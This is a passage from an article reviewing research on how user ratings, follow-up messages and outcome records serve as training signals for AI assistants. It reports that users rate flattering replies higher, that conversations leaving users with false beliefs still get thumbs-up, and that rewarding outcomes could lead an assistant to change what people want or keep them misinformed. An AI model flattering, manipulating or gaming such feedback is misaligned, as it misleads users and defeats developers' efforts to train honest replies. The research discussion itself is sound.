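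Few users give any rating, so developers can't assume that those who do are typical. Only about one Meta AI message in a thousand received a heart, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings.

### How people rate flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on flattering replies. In one of its three experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. They were randomly assigned either a model that endorsed what they had done or one that didn't.

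People who talked to the flattering model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, 50% of participants who wrote to the other person after flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after non-flattering advice.

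Some people may simply want support, and a developer shouldn't assume they are mistaken. But participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". If they valued its opinion because they believed it was impartial, their approval rested on a mistake. This makes it less plausible that their high ratings reflect what they really wanted.

The experiments leave some questions open. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so the difference in ratings could come from a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and didn't ask participants weeks later whether they were glad of the advice.

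### When users never notice the harm

Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to flag real conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

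The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect a friendlier mood in conversations about relationships.

Ratings were much lower when there were signs that the user had already acted on the advice in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me." The classifier often relied on signs of regret to identify these cases, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected.

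However, ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. This seriously limits hindsight feedback, which helps only if people discover the truth. A customer finds out that the television isn't 8K when it arrives, but someone who wrongly believes his neighbours are spying on him may never find out.

These data come only from people who chose to rate a conversation, and each rating covers the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier makes mistakes, and it usually measured potential harm because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards.

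A preference model does not necessarily reproduce the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, then selected replies with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The selection hardly changed how often the replies encouraged deference. This is a better result than users' ratings would suggest, but a developer who wants to discourage such replies would need an additional signal.

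### What users write next

Users reveal a good deal about a reply in their next message, without being asked to rate it. They may correct a mistake, repeat an instruction or thank the assistant. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

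A complaint is more specific than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was wrong. But it doesn't always mean the reply was bad. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been a good answer to the original request. Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised models for complying with harmful requests the models should have refused.

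They had GPT-4o mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Including the complaints often helped the smaller models on a set of short questions but hurt them on longer, more complex ones.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such results underestimate the value of complaints because AI judges miss the resulting improvements. The researchers first planted errors in good replies, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to repair 2,000 faulty replies, with and without simulated feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 replies from real conversations, using what the users had actually written.

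| Replies | Model making the repair | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers next selected cases in which only the repair made with feedback had fixed the problem. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which reply was better, without showing it the feedback, and counted ties as failures. For real conversations, it chose the fixed reply 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had made the repairs and 54% when Qwen3-8B had.

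The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. An AI system judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed well with human checks for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly for real conversations (kappa 0.24). In real conversations, a problem also counted as fixed whenever the new reply did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint.

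Still, Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern. On one dataset, a reward model scored the reply based on the complaint above a fresh reply in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in only 19% when it wasn't. Human annotators who see only the original request may well make the same mistake, since they don't know which meaning the user intended.

### Training on the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid separate judges altogether. Their method measures how the user's next message changes the model's own view of its reply. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_i$ for the $i$th token of the reply, $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it, and $o$ for the user's next message. The credit for each token is

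$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the model gave the first unnecessary word a probability of 0.5 before it read the complaint and 0.1 afterwards. The credit is then log(0.1/0.5), or −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. "Yes" itself loses little or nothing, so the method assigns credit within a turn as well as between turns.

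The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models. Its scores rose on all five reported tests, including from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved much more on that test (from 37.9 to 46.1) but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions. The researchers didn't ask real users whether they preferred the trained models.

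A user's next message gives little hindsight, because it usually shows how they felt on reading the reply. The man with the piano would have written "perfect, I'll send it." In about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the original dataset, the user left after a single reply without writing again, and the log doesn't record whether they were satisfied or had given up.

### The case against judging by outcomes

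A developer could reward only results, since people are so easily misled into approving a bad reply, but differences in results are hard to detect because results depend on much more than the assistant. Suppose one reply leads to a good outcome 55% of the time and another 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a developer would need to follow about 1,600 conversations with each reply. If judges who compare the two replies directly pick the better one 70% of the time, about 50 judgments are enough. But when the worse reply looks better to the judges, 50 judgments may favor it just as strongly.

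Outcomes also take time to appear. By the time the man regrets his letter, the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it, and most users would be hard to reach a year later. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a service, can be much harder to model than hearts. Simulated outcomes are available immediately, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of events.

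Uesato and colleagues raised a more worrying objection, that rewarding outcomes can encourage an assistant to change what people want. The shopping task rules this out by fixing the requirement in advance. But a real chatbot could persuade a customer that she never needed 8K resolution, and she might then be happy with the wrong television for years.

Waiting for users to rate the results could also reward an assistant for keeping them misinformed, because a user who never discovers a false claim rates the result as highly as one who received honest advice. Simulated hindsight can avoid this by revealing the truth even when a real user would never learn it, but only if the simulator has accurate information. A simulator that predicts how the user will feel would reproduce the user's false belief.

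As with manipulation, judging each reply separately helps only if the annotator recognises the false statement.

### What each signal detects

| Signal | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's thumb or heart on a reply | Obvious faults and an unpleasant tone | Flattery, false claims that the user believes, and the views of people who don't rate |
| Annotator's judgment of a reply | Mistakes that the annotator can check, and some manipulation | The user's private aims and most later consequences |
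| User's rating at the end | Slow or repetitive conversations | False claims that the user hasn't discovered |
| User's next message | Misunderstandings, ignored instructions and mistakes that the user notices | Unnoticed mistakes and users who leave in silence |
| Record of the outcome | Whether the task succeeded | Bad methods, changed goals and causes outside the assistant's control |
| User's rating after the outcome | Broken promises and early regret | Lasting false beliefs and consequences that come later still |
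| User's judgment on reflection | Conflicts with lasting values | False beliefs that survive reflection, and people whom the developer can't reach |

A developer can check the faster signals against the slower ones without collecting the slower ones for every conversation. In the shopping study, ratings given after the outcome differed by 1.06 points between the two chatbots. Given how much those ratings varied, asking 30 people per chatbot would have revealed the difference about 86% of the time, whereas collecting a larger number of immediate ratings would hardly have helped. The difference was unusually large because one chatbot made false claims about the one feature customers needed. Detecting whether an assistant's letters damage family relationships would take many more people and a much longer wait.
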